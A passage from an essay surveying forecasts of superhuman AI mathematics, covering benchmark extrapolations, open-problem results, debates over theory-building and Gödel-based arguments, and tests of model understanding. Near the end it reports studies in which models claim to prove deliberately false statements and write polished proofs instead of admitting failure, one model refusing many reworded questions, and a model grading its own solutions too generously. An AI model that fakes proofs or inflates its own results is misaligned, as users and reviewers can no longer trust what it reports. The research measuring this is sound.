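$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which can grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Here $L(0.05)\approx-2.94$ and $L(0.48)\approx-0.08$, a rise of 2.86 in ten months, or about 0.286 a month. Four more months at the same rate would bring the log-odds to about 1.07 in September, and

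$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.07}}\approx 0.74.$$

The line therefore predicts a score of about 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which the line does not reach until about June 2027.

Epoch had changed the test in between, so the scores alone don't show that progress had sped up. In June 2026 it corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. Suppose that a quarter of the original Tier 4 problems had this flaw. The first two scores should then have been about 6.7% and 64%, and the line through them predicts 87% for September. In this example, correcting the test accounts for more than half of the gap, though the real share could be higher or lower.

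With only 50 problems, the score of 48% also has a random error of about seven percentage points either way. If the score were 55%, the prediction for September would rise to 81%. Like Szegedy's extrapolation, this line is drawn through only two points, so a small change in one moves the forecast a lot.

The September score is also a poor starting point for the next forecast. It reflects about one missed problem, so a much stronger model could improve by only that one. The test therefore can't show how much stronger that model is, or how long it will be before models can solve the next kind of problem.

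He infers from the recent scores that AI can now solve a generic well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. FrontierMath does not support such a broad claim. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers, and a model only has to produce the right number. It can sometimes find that number by calculating examples and extrapolating from a pattern it hasn't proved.

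Epoch's set of open problems is a better test of superhuman mathematics. In May 2026, about five hundred mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to propose questions that nobody could answer, and graded each by how much a solution would matter. The reported results are as of autumn 2026.

| Grade | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
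| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 10 |

Of the ten solved problems, AI solved five alone and five with people, so machines working by themselves solved about 10% of all the problems. The total will rise as people and machines keep trying, since these results cover only the first few months. Problems in the top two grades were solved about as often as the others (two of nine, against eight of forty), although nine problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, a problem's importance will be a poor guide to how soon a machine can solve it.

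### Selected successes, cost and commercial interest

The open-problem set is useful partly because it records failures, which announcements usually omit. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's questions that a public database listed as open, and it solved four autonomously. Most of the open questions it answered were quite elementary. The solution to one further question was more or less in the literature already, because a nearly identical problem had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Aletheia and Harmonic's Aristotle had resolved 13 of the roughly 700 questions by September 2026, according to He.

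The successes may also be of a special kind. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the excitement in July 2026 when AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939. Claude found a counterexample for three or more variables, but the two-variable case is still open. A commenter on *Requiem for a Field?*, a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, argued that the biggest AI results were counterexamples, sharper bounds and better algorithms. People avoid such work because it is tedious and often leads nowhere, so a machine that can keep searching has an advantage. In August, Gowers made a similar observation about counterexamples.

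The Riemann proof weakens this objection, because it proves a conjecture instead of refuting one, though Alpöge guided the work. The trend also counts against it. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from after the 2025 Olympiad, Litt said the open problems AI had solved by then were at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem. The best results of 2026 were far beyond that. Selective publicity makes machines look more reliable than they are, but if companies always publicise their best results, those results can still show improvement. However, some of the improvement could come from more attempts, and outsiders rarely know how many there were.

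Cost could also slow progress. If a system is a tenth as likely to solve a harder problem on each attempt, it needs about ten times as many attempts. Feng and colleagues found that more computing greatly improved accuracy on Olympiad problems before the gains levelled off. But their January 2026 model matched the performance of the July 2025 model with about a hundredth of the computing. In the Princeton University talk abstract *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, Sanjeev Arora gives a cost of $20 to $30 per problem for a system that did well on hard Olympiad-style proofs. Cost therefore looks more likely to delay progress than to block it permanently, at least if efficiency keeps improving.

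Hilton's definition includes a time limit but no price limit, so a machine that cost $1 million per theorem could satisfy it but would not put many mathematicians out of work.

AI companies have an interest in forecasts of short timelines. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* says their predictions of superhuman science have served as marketing. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and it hired Tsimerman the week of his forecast. Woit calls him a very special case, a competitive problem-solver who had just won the top prize and whom OpenAI could pay far more than a university could.

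Tsimerman had already stopped taking graduate students, though, because he feared preparing them for careers that might not exist. That suggests he means what he says, whoever employs him. Litt, who works at a university, has shifted his views in the same direction. As with the Riemann proof, the companies' interests cast more doubt on their accounts of how little help a machine received than on the mathematics.

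Woit's own doubts are about the kind of mathematics involved. In July 2026 he said he had not seen AI agents do anything new and important that he would care about, but added that "maybe that's just a matter of time".

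## The forecast that theory-building will take longer

Many mathematicians share Woit's doubts about the kind of mathematics that machines produce. They expect machines to answer more and more of the questions people set, but think people will keep inventing the definitions, questions and frameworks for much longer. Klainerman (2026), an expert on the mathematics of black holes, makes this case at length in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written in October, a month before the Riemann proof. He argues that even if machines one day did all the theorem-proving, people would still have to decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating.

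### No score for a good definition

Reinforcement learning needs a score. Lean can score a proof, but nobody has written a program that reliably tells a fruitful definition from a pointless one. Klainerman asks what loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) would have led a machine to calculus or the theory of evolution. The value of a definition depends largely on what people later do with it, which isn't known while a model is being trained.

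His best example is about equations. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree two using arithmetic and a square root, and longer formulas of the same type exist for degrees three and four. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula covers every equation of degree five. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by attaching a group of symmetries to each equation.

The equation $(x^2-2)(x^2-3)=0$ has four solutions: $\sqrt2$, $-\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$. Swapping $\sqrt2$ with $-\sqrt2$ preserves every algebraic relation among the solutions that uses only rational numbers, but swapping $\sqrt2$ with $\sqrt3$ does not, because only one of them squares to 2. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the solutions, four preserve all the relations, and these form the equation's group. Galois showed that arithmetic and roots are enough to solve an equation exactly when its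 group breaks down into sufficiently simple pieces. They are enough for $x^5-2=0$ but not for $x^5-x-1=0$.

Klainerman says mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. But Abel had already settled the famous question, so a program that scored the two men by the open problems they closed would have ranked Abel higher. Klainerman makes a similar point about Descartes, whose translation of geometry into algebra at first did little more than prove old theorems.

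The other difficulty is training data, because papers and books record an idea only after someone has found words for it. Klainerman thinks models therefore never see the thinking that came before. Litt gave Epoch AI a similar account of teaching. He can tell his students how to think about a mathematical object, but that is only a hint, and they have to play with the object before it means much to them, which he calls making friends with it. His example was Gestalten, a new kind of space that Scholze was developing. A model could look up the paper, but Litt doubted that it could get to know the object unless someone trained a new model.

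Klainerman also ties creativity to free will and to life in a human body, and he doubts that the mind is entirely physical. His point about scores doesn't depend on any of these views.

### Who holds the view, and with what dates

Around the time it launched FrontierMath in late 2024, Epoch AI interviewed Tao, Gowers, the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds and the Olympiad expert Evan Chen. All four thought that machines could in principle automate mathematical research. The obstacles they described had little to do with theory-building. Tao said that some research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers, and that mathematicians publish their best proofs but leave out the failures that students learn from. Chen even expected language models to be very good at making conjectures, because they draw on every field at once, whereas people go to conferences and hope to find a connection.

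Models have since solved many research problems, even though the literature still leaves out most failed attempts. Reinforcement learning let them make and correct their own mistakes. This weakens the argument that the missing data will hold models back, at least where a program can check the results. The more serious obstacle is that there is no such program for definitions.

Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the organisers of First Proof, was more directly sceptical about models producing new ideas. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports his reply to a school student who feared that models would make mathematicians useless. Hairer said that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" and that he had seen no plausible example of a language model "coming up with a genuinely new idea and/or concept". He said this in February, three months before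 the unit-distance result. Whether that result would change his mind probably depends on whether he counts a new combination of known methods as a new idea.

His fellow organiser Lauren Williams explained why First Proof could not test this forecast. She divides research into finding a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those. First Proof tested only the last stage because it was the easiest to measure.

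Deng's forecast that machines would fill in technical details allowed for a good deal of progress, because he added that as AI got stronger, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Understanding AI traces the idea to Jordan Ellenberg, who predicted in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong* that if machines took over much of research, mathematicians would reclassify that work as computation. This fairly describes what happened to long calculations by hand, but it makes Deng's forecast very hard to refute. If a machine invented a good definition, mathematicians could decide that finding such definitions had become a technical detail.

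Litt gave Epoch AI a more detailed version around the start of 2026. He said models were better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code helps, but much weaker in algebraic geometry, where they mostly searched the literature for something close to the problem and added a step or two. The three or four models that were good at mathematics also tended to solve the same problems, whereas mathematicians vary widely in how they think. Litt suggested treating a model as one more mathematician with its own strengths and weaknesses. If abilities stay this uneven, machines could surpass everyone in some fields while people would still have plenty to do in others.

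He also listed what would change his mind: an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, a theory, or a technique with no obvious precursor. He had not seen any of these from a model. But he did not think mathematics had a secret ingredient. He thought the main obstacle was that models could not work on one thing for six months, as people do, and he expected them to become good at research once they could. Litt thinks the barrier is probably temporary, while Klainerman sees a difference in kind.

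| Forecaster | Stated | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borcherds | about late 2024 | AI overtakes people at research | about ten years |
| Tao | about late 2024 | AI does research unassisted | very unlikely within three to four years |
| Litt | about January 2026 | AI has advantages over people in many areas | very likely within 15 to 20 years |
| Hairer | February 2026 | a genuinely new idea from a language model | none given |
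| Litt | April 2026 | AI's mathematics is better than any person's in many measurable ways | within 20 years |
| Deng | July 2026 | people build theories, AI does technical details | none given |
| Tsimerman | July 2026 | AI is superhuman, including at conjectures and definitions | a few years |
| Klainerman | October 2026 | people keep the main creative tasks | none given |

Hairer, Deng and Klainerman single out new ideas or theories as the part left to humans, but none of them says for how long. Borcherds, Tao and Litt give dates for research in general. Only Tsimerman gives a date for a target that explicitly includes definitions, and he expects machines to meet it soon. Klainerman, who reports that part of Tsimerman's Fields Medal lecture, calls the prediction irresponsible because it demoralises young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about announcing the prediction, but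 it doesn't make it less likely to come true.

### The barrier that keeps moving

Tsimerman thinks mathematicians have made this mistake before. He told Understanding AI that people first said a machine that could speak would never do mathematics, and later that one that could do contest problems would never do research. Borcherds made a similar point about chess in his interview with Epoch AI. Twenty or thirty years earlier, strong players had told him that computers would soon stop improving because there were things about chess they would never understand, but the computers kept getting better.

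A run of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust the next one, but the cases differ in how easily results can be checked. The rules of chess determine who won, and a careful reader or a program can usually check an answer to a contest problem or an open question. Nobody can check in this way whether a definition is a good one. Speech is a better precedent for Tsimerman's argument, since models learned to write well mostly from examples, without a program that could certify good prose. But they had an enormous amount of text to learn from, and there are far fewer definitions as fruitful as Galois's.

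Greg Burnham, who measures AI's abilities at Epoch AI, thinks mathematicians are often tempted to comment on what models can do now without considering where they are heading. But in the summer of 2026 he told Understanding AI that the evidence fitted two outcomes. Models could stop improving before they produce genuinely new ideas, or more training could enable them to do so. He therefore does not conclude that Tsimerman is right.

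The disagreement also came up on a panel in Philadelphia on 26 July, transcribed in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). The mathematician Steven Strogatz, one of the hosts, had heard colleagues say that people still have better taste in what is interesting, but he thought this would be true only in the short term. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, replied that current systems can improve at anything they can "hill climb" (make repeated small changes that raise a score), whereas mathematicians train students for situations unlike any they have seen. Vakil thought people who predict a time without human mathematicians "need some evidence".

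Developers could try to turn taste into a score, for example by training a model to predict how mathematicians would rate a question. Litt expects people to attempt something like this. The model might be good at recognising the sort of question mathematicians already like, but less useful for judging an unfamiliar idea. In 1831 the Paris Academy turned down Galois's memoir because its referees could not follow it, and a model trained on their judgements would presumably have given it a low score.

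### Concepts and links that machines have found

Ellenberg's book had predicted that people would stay just ahead of computers. In October 2025 he asked Adam Wagner at Google DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve on a question about shuffling. AlphaEvolve has a language model write short programs, then repeatedly alters the ones that work best. Quanta Magazine describes the experiment.

Three numbered cards can appear in six orders, such as 213 or 321. Mathematicians rank these orders by which ones can lead to others through certain swaps. They study intervals, each made up of two orders and every order that lies between them. The interval from 213 to 321 also contains 231 and 312, and its diagram is a square. With more cards, the intervals become far more complicated. Ellenberg and four colleagues wanted to find the intervals with the largest d-invariant, a measure of complexity that appears in several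 areas of mathematics.

AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg realised that when the number of cards was a power of 2, the program shrank to about five lines, short enough to analyse by hand. The group then found that the intervals the program described were hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a square or a cube. Nobody had been looking for hypercubes, and Geordie Williamson, another member of the group, said the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

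People supplied the question about d-invariants and recognised what the answer contained, but AlphaEvolve found the objects. On Litt's account of how theories begin, that contribution matters more than it might seem. He told Epoch AI that ordinary mathematicians work through many examples and notice patterns, which others then turn into definitions. The theory-building that people credit to brilliant individuals depends on that earlier work. Machines could therefore take over much of the work that leads up to a theory before anyone sees them build one.

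Credit is harder to assign in a project by Vakil, Jim Bryan and Balázs Elek. They were studying the ways to place a sphere inside certain spaces using polynomials. A pattern they expected only as the degree went to infinity was appearing much sooner, and they wanted to prove it. They gave a simpler case to a system built on Google's Gemini, and its proof revealed a structure that had not been obvious. From this they saw how to prove a much more general result, sketched the argument and had the system fill in the details.

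Vakil said that the clarity of the first proof gave them a new idea, but asked, "Who is that idea due to?" He thought he would have found it himself with enough time, then said he wasn't sure. People had chosen the problem and recognized that the proof contained more than an answer. The system may still have produced the idea, even if it didn't identify the idea as important.

A machine's method has also proved useful on a problem other than the one it was found for. On the July panel, Alex Kontorovich said that about a week after OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, mathematicians used the ideas to resolve the sum-product problem, which asks whether a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. He called the two problems completely unrelated. But Erdős had posed the original question, and people noticed where else the method would work.

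None of these machines chose a question that people then took up. Some programs do choose their own questions. Colton's HR had already invented a class of numbers this way, and Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that algorithms had in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with minimal human help. But producing a conjecture that mathematicians care about seems much harder, since no major one had passed He's Birch Test by September.

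### Views after the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test of whether a machine would need to build a theory. Litt told Epoch AI that a proof would presumably involve objects and theories that did not yet exist. He thought the proof should look like André Weil's proof of a related theorem. He gave about a 15% chance that one of the attempts to adapt Weil's argument would work within ten years, and predicted that AI would not solve any of the prize problems autonomously in that time.

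Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis before the end of 2026, using a method derived from Stepanov's instead of Weil's. Litt's prediction about autonomy is consistent with that proof, because Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result may contradict the prediction if the proof is correct and the agents had no mathematical help.

Mathematicians still cannot say whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford compares it with OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. He said the October proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together, while the new one, at first glance, used "completely different ingredients". Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the new proof was theory-building and how much relied on existing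 techniques. According to Understanding AI, the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

If the proof required new theory, Claude probably helped to build it, since Alpöge credits Claude with crucial steps. If it didn't, existing theory can prove more than many mathematicians believed, and machines can solve some of the hardest problems without inventing new theory. Both possibilities count against the expectation that such problems would remain unsolved until people had built the right theory, but neither shows that a machine can build a theory by itself.

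In April, Tao told Quanta Magazine that current AIs were like jumping robots that could sometimes reach the top of a six-foot wall no person could climb, but could not plan a route up Everest. The comparison still fits fairly well. Alpöge chose much of the approach in the Riemann proof, so the AIs perhaps still needed a person to guide them, but the steps they completed were far harder than the comparison suggests. Igor Pak went further than Tao and expected some problems, such as whether $\pi+e$ is rational, to stay open for centuries, with AI unable to make any progress on them.

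Litt has most clearly changed his forecasts, although he did so before the Riemann proof. Soon after telling Epoch AI that he had seen no sign of theory-building, he wrote that he expected to lose his bet on top-journal papers. By April he had told Quanta Magazine that he would be "shocked" if AI tools were not producing better mathematics than every person, in many measurable ways, within 20 years. He did not say whether those ways included building theories. Litt, Hairer, Deng, Gowers, Borcherds and Chen are not known to have revised their views of theory-building since the proof.

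The position still had defenders after the announcement. The Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that as proofs become plentiful, the scarce skill will be judging which questions and answers matter. It gives no reason why machines could not acquire that judgement too, so it is better read as advice about what to reward in people than as a forecast.

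### Rules for deciding whether a machine has built a theory

A forecaster could turn the disagreement into a bet on whether a machine will introduce a definition that no person had suggested to it. Mathematicians who had no part in that work would then have to use the definition to prove results whose statements don't mention it. Scholze's perfectoid spaces would pass this test if a machine had invented them. Results that do mention the definition wouldn't count, because it is easy to invent a definition and prove theorems about it that interest nobody.

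Litt suggested to Epoch AI that one way to tell whether a proof contains a really new idea is to wait five years and see how many new results use that idea. His example was the polynomial method, which came from the proof of a conjecture about finite fields and has been very influential since.

Kontorovich said on the panel that citation measures have almost no correlation with quality in mathematics. He said that some Fields medallists have an h-index of four, meaning four papers with at least four citations each, but not five with at least five. So although counting citations would be easier, specialists would have to apply the rule by reading the later proofs and deciding whether the definition actually helped to prove the results. They might disagree, and Kontorovich admitted that he had dismissed as uninteresting some results that he later saw as breakthroughs.

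The rule should probably ignore later use by the same company's models, because a company could otherwise have them use its definition in thousands of papers. It would also be fair to compare the machine's definitions with a sample of those people published in the same year, since most human definitions also get little later use.

Such a rule resolves slowly. With a five-year wait, a fruitful definition that a machine introduced in 2028 might not be recognized as such until 2033. Galois's work would have failed the test, because he submitted his memoir in 1831, Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, and Camille Jordan's treatise, which made the subject widely known, appeared in 1870. A "no" after five years would therefore often mean only that it was too early to tell. The rule could return a "yes" much sooner, since the unit-distance ideas were useful on another problem within about a week,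 but one application is weak evidence of a theory.

Later work can also change the material being judged. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Tao on the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Someone who finds the right proof may replace the machine's definition with a better one. The judges would then have to decide whether the machine still deserved credit, much as historians do when a later mathematician tidies up an earlier one's idea.

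A quicker test, taking weeks, could directly measure one part of theory-building, the ability to become familiar with a new mathematical object. Researchers could give a model a definition that appeared after its training ended and ask it to work out examples and propose questions. Specialists would compare the results with those of good graduate students, without knowing which were which.

Researchers could also train a model only on mathematics written before Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces, then see whether it invents something equivalent while working on the problems of the time. The judges would already know that the definition was worth having. Training the model would be expensive, though, and a machine that found a different but equally good framework would fail unless the judges could recognise its value without waiting years to see what people did with it.

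## The claim that machines prove theorems without understanding them

If a machine did invent something like perfectoid spaces, some people would still deny that it understood them. The forecast depends on what they mean. Some think no machine could ever understand mathematics, so they forecast that it will never happen. Others claim only that today's systems don't understand it. Experiments can test that claim, and better systems could make it false. Others are mainly worried about whether people will understand the proofs. They expect machines to prove theorems that no human understands, and this could become more common as machines improve.

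### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known mathematical argument that machines will never match human mathematical understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Let $F$ be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply. $F$ is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. As Enayat (2026) summarises in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Gödel showed that if $F$ is consistent and includes a modest amount of arithmetic, there are statements about arithmetic that it cannot prove. If $F$ includes slightly more arithmetic, one of these is the statement that $F$ is consistent.

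Gödel constructed a statement $G_F$ that is true exactly when $F$ has no proof of it. Suppose $F$ did prove $G_F$. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that $F$ can reproduce, so $F$ could also prove that a proof of $G_F$ exists. But that amounts to proving $G_F$ is false, so $F$ would be inconsistent. A consistent $F$ therefore has no proof of $G_F$, which makes $G_F$ true.

Lucas and Penrose used this to argue that no machine can match human mathematicians. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

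1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly those statements about arithmetic that human mathematicians could ever prove, given enough time and the chance to correct their slips. Those statements are the theorems of some formal system $F$.
2. Mathematicians can see that $F$ is consistent, because its theorems are the ones they can prove themselves, and what they prove is true.
3. They also know Gödel's theorem, so they can conclude that $G_F$ is true.
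4. $F$ cannot prove $G_F$, so the machine can't either.
5. Mathematicians can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step. So no such machine exists.

Giving the machine $G_F$ as an extra axiom doesn't defeat Lucas's argument. The result is a new formal system with its own unprovable statement, so he could repeat the argument.

The weak point is step 2, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already explained in 1960. People can prove that if $F$ is consistent, then $G_F$ is true, but $F$ can prove that too. To conclude that $G_F$ is true, they would have to know that $F$ is consistent. A system that matched everything mathematicians can do would probably be too complicated for anyone to prove consistent. Mathematicians might be confident in their own mathematics and still not recognise $F$ as a description of it.

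Mathematicians don't always see whether even a simple system of axioms is consistent. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that the natural axioms for sets contradict one another. Klowden and Tao recall that in 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent. He withdrew the claim after others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument.

The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* in 1995 and found several errors in how Penrose had used Gödel's results. Feferman was inclined to agree with Penrose's conclusion, because he thought it very implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen the case for it.

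In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human mind could ever solve. He believed that the mind does surpass machines but didn't claim to have proved it. He also accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, although nobody could prove the equivalence. In two papers from 2018, the philosopher Peter Koellner stated explicit rules for reasoning about truth and about what people can prove in principle. Gödel's either-or statement follows from those rules, but neither half follows on its own.

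If Lucas and Penrose are right, machines will never be able to prove everything that people could prove. But practically every theorem in the journals follows from the standard axioms, so a machine could in principle prove it, and mathematicians hardly ever need a statement like $G_F$ in their work. A machine could therefore meet Tsimerman's forecast, or prove the Riemann hypothesis without help, even if Lucas was right. If the argument fails, that removes one reason for saying "never" but doesn't imply any date.

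People also argue that language models cannot understand because all they do is predict the next word. Williamson replies by covering one symbol in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. Any mathematician can guess that the symbol stands for a point. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. Williamson concludes that a system very good at predicting the next word must have some sort of understanding. This is a good answer to the claim that prediction can never involve understanding, but it doesn't show how much understanding today's models have.

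### Stating a concept and using it

Teachers use a few exam questions to judge whether a student understands a whole topic. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Let $f^*$ be the correct way to sort examples of a concept from non-examples, and let $f$ be one person's way. A good exam is a set of questions $S$ such that anyone whose $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ also agrees with it everywhere else. A machine might agree with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ and still go wrong elsewhere, in ways no person would. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

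"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and just as often to edit an example as asked. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

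People can also recite a definition and then misuse it, as some calculus students do. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. They also tried a stricter exam that required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed it did only slightly better on further questions.

None of the 32 concepts comes from pure mathematics, but *CORE* (2025) reports something similar there. Models that failed an exercise could usually describe the concept involved accurately when asked. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that if a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then $p$ divides the constant term and $q$ divides the leading coefficient (the rational root theorem). But when the researchers swapped the numerator and denominator in the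 problem, it reasoned as before and got the wrong answer.

These models are now several generations old, so they are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. The results are still a reason not to treat a definition, or an exam designed for people, as proof that a machine has understood something.

### Altered problems

A model that has only memorised a method should fail when someone changes a problem so that the method no longer works. In the earlier example, $n^2+3n$ is even for every whole number $n$. The same argument works if the 3 is changed to a 5, but if it is changed to a 4, the expression is odd whenever $n$ is odd. A model that had learned only the pattern of the proof might give it for all three versions.

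*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies this idea to hard problems from the MATH collection. Annotators wrote a simple version of each problem, usually by changing its numbers, that could be solved by the same method. They also wrote a hard version that made the old method fail, for example by removing a symmetry that had simplified the calculation. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that all six models it tested did worse on the hard versions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones.

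A drop of ten percentage points is much smaller than one would expect from a model that had only memorised the method, and some of it is probably because the altered problems were harder. The models also changed their approach more on the hard versions than on the simple ones, starting from the first steps of their solutions, so they were at least partly responding to the change.

Small changes to a problem affected earlier models far more. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), changing a number or inserting a clause could lower accuracy on school problems by more than 60% in GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of contest problems in 13 ways and found that most leading models still performed well, although Claude refused to answer many of the altered questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can run, lost up to 54% of their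 accuracy on average. Sensitivity to wording now looks like a minor problem for the strongest systems.

### Finding the idea behind a solution

Another way to test understanding is to ask a model for the main idea of a solution. *The Missing Primitive* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the essential observation that explains why a problem can be solved. If the problem were to prove that $n^2+3n$ is even for every integer $n$, the main idea would be that the expression equals $n(n+3)$ and that $n$ and $n+3$ are never both odd. General advice such as "try factoring" would not count, and neither would a complete proof.

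Twelve models were each tested in four ways on 182 difficult problems. For four of the models, the scores below are the percentages of problems on which each succeeded.

| Model | States the idea from the problem alone | Solves the problem | Extracts the idea from a correct solution | Solves the problem when given the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 67 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59 | 51 | 98 | 72 |
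| Qwen3.6-27B | 25 | 53 | 92 | 79 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 7 | 13 | 49 | 32 |

Qwen3.6-27B's low score for stating the main idea of a solution mostly indicates that it cannot name the idea in advance. It solved about as many problems as GPT-5.4-mini but could state the idea far less often, and its score fell from 53% to 41% when it was given the idea it had stated itself. These results seem to fit the description of a machine that gets right answers without understanding them. But the idea was rarely missing from its working on problems it had solved without stating the idea first. It often appeared about a quarter of the way through, after an attempt that didn't use it, and people also find ideas by trying things out.

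GPT-5.4 had the opposite difficulty. It often stated the right idea but failed to solve the problem because it lacked a technical fact or made a mistake carrying out the plan. Xing and colleagues conclude that finding the idea is the main bottleneck for language models, since 84% of all failures occurred on problems where the model had not stated it correctly. That figure pools all 12 models, most of which are much weaker than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 failed to solve 60 problems and missed the idea on only 32, so missed ideas can account for at most about half of its failures.

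GPT-5.4's score for stating ideas may be slightly too high, because the same model wrote the first draft of each reference answer. It was given the solution, and three people with graduate training in mathematics then reviewed the drafts. Models from the same company may describe ideas in similar terms, which would make their answers more likely to match the references.

The scores for extracting an idea from a finished solution are harder to reconcile with the claim that machines don't understand the theorems they prove. Avigad's list of abilities includes picking out the step that makes a proof work, and GPT-5.4 did this every time. However, these were exam-style problems with fairly short solutions, so the result may not carry over to a hundred-page research proof.

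### False statements and faulty proofs

A mathematician who understands a subject will usually become suspicious when asked to prove something false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of whether models do the same on MathArena, a platform that researchers in Zurich and Sofia maintain. They altered 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers to contradict the papers' results, for example by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove the altered statements. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it could not prove it.

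| Model | Answers research questions correctly | Does not claim to prove a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered more than half the research questions correctly but claimed to prove about 95% of the false statements. That combination would be very strange in a human expert. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same behavior in First Proof's first trial, where models that failed produced long, carefully typeset proofs instead of admitting failure.

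The models may try to prove false statements because they are trained to be helpful, rather than because they lack understanding. A request to prove a statement implies that it is true, and a model trained to be helpful may go along with it. The results for OpenAI's two models support this explanation. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on false statements rose by 34 percentage points, while the score on research questions rose by only seven. A large gain in understanding should have raised both scores substantially. It seems more likely that OpenAI trained the newer model to check whether a statement is true before trying to prove it.

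*Soohak* (2026) is a set of 439 problems by 64 mathematicians. Some are badly posed, and the right response to those is to stop and point out the flaw. No model did so on more than half of the badly posed problems. The models named in the results include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are older than the best models on MathArena.

Models do better when explicitly asked to find mistakes. MathArena had three models grade solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had people review the grades. GPT-5.4 came within 0.6 percentage points of the final score for each of the three models whose solutions it graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own solutions 86% and Claude's 66%, which human review lowered to 74% and 47%. The reviewers could see the automated grades, which may have influenced theirs, and there were only six problems. Still, GPT-5.4 can evidently find errors in proofs when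 asked, even though it often didn't notice that it was proving something false.

Some failures come from missing the purpose of a question. In October 2026, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* reported that GPT models had proposed solutions to roughly 60% of 200 randomly chosen open conjectures. Some of these solutions fit the wording of a conjecture but not its authors' intention. One model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample. The conjecture's authors had presumably not ruled out this case explicitly because every specialist would exclude it automatically. A model that misses such a convention has not fully understood the question, though it may have helped the authors state it properly.

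### How well the results are holding up

The best documented of these weaknesses in models from 2026 are accepting false statements and misreading the purpose of a question. Fragility under rewording has mostly disappeared from the leading systems. GPT-6 Astra and the version of Claude that Alpöge worked with are newer than the models described above and seem to have no published scores on these tests.

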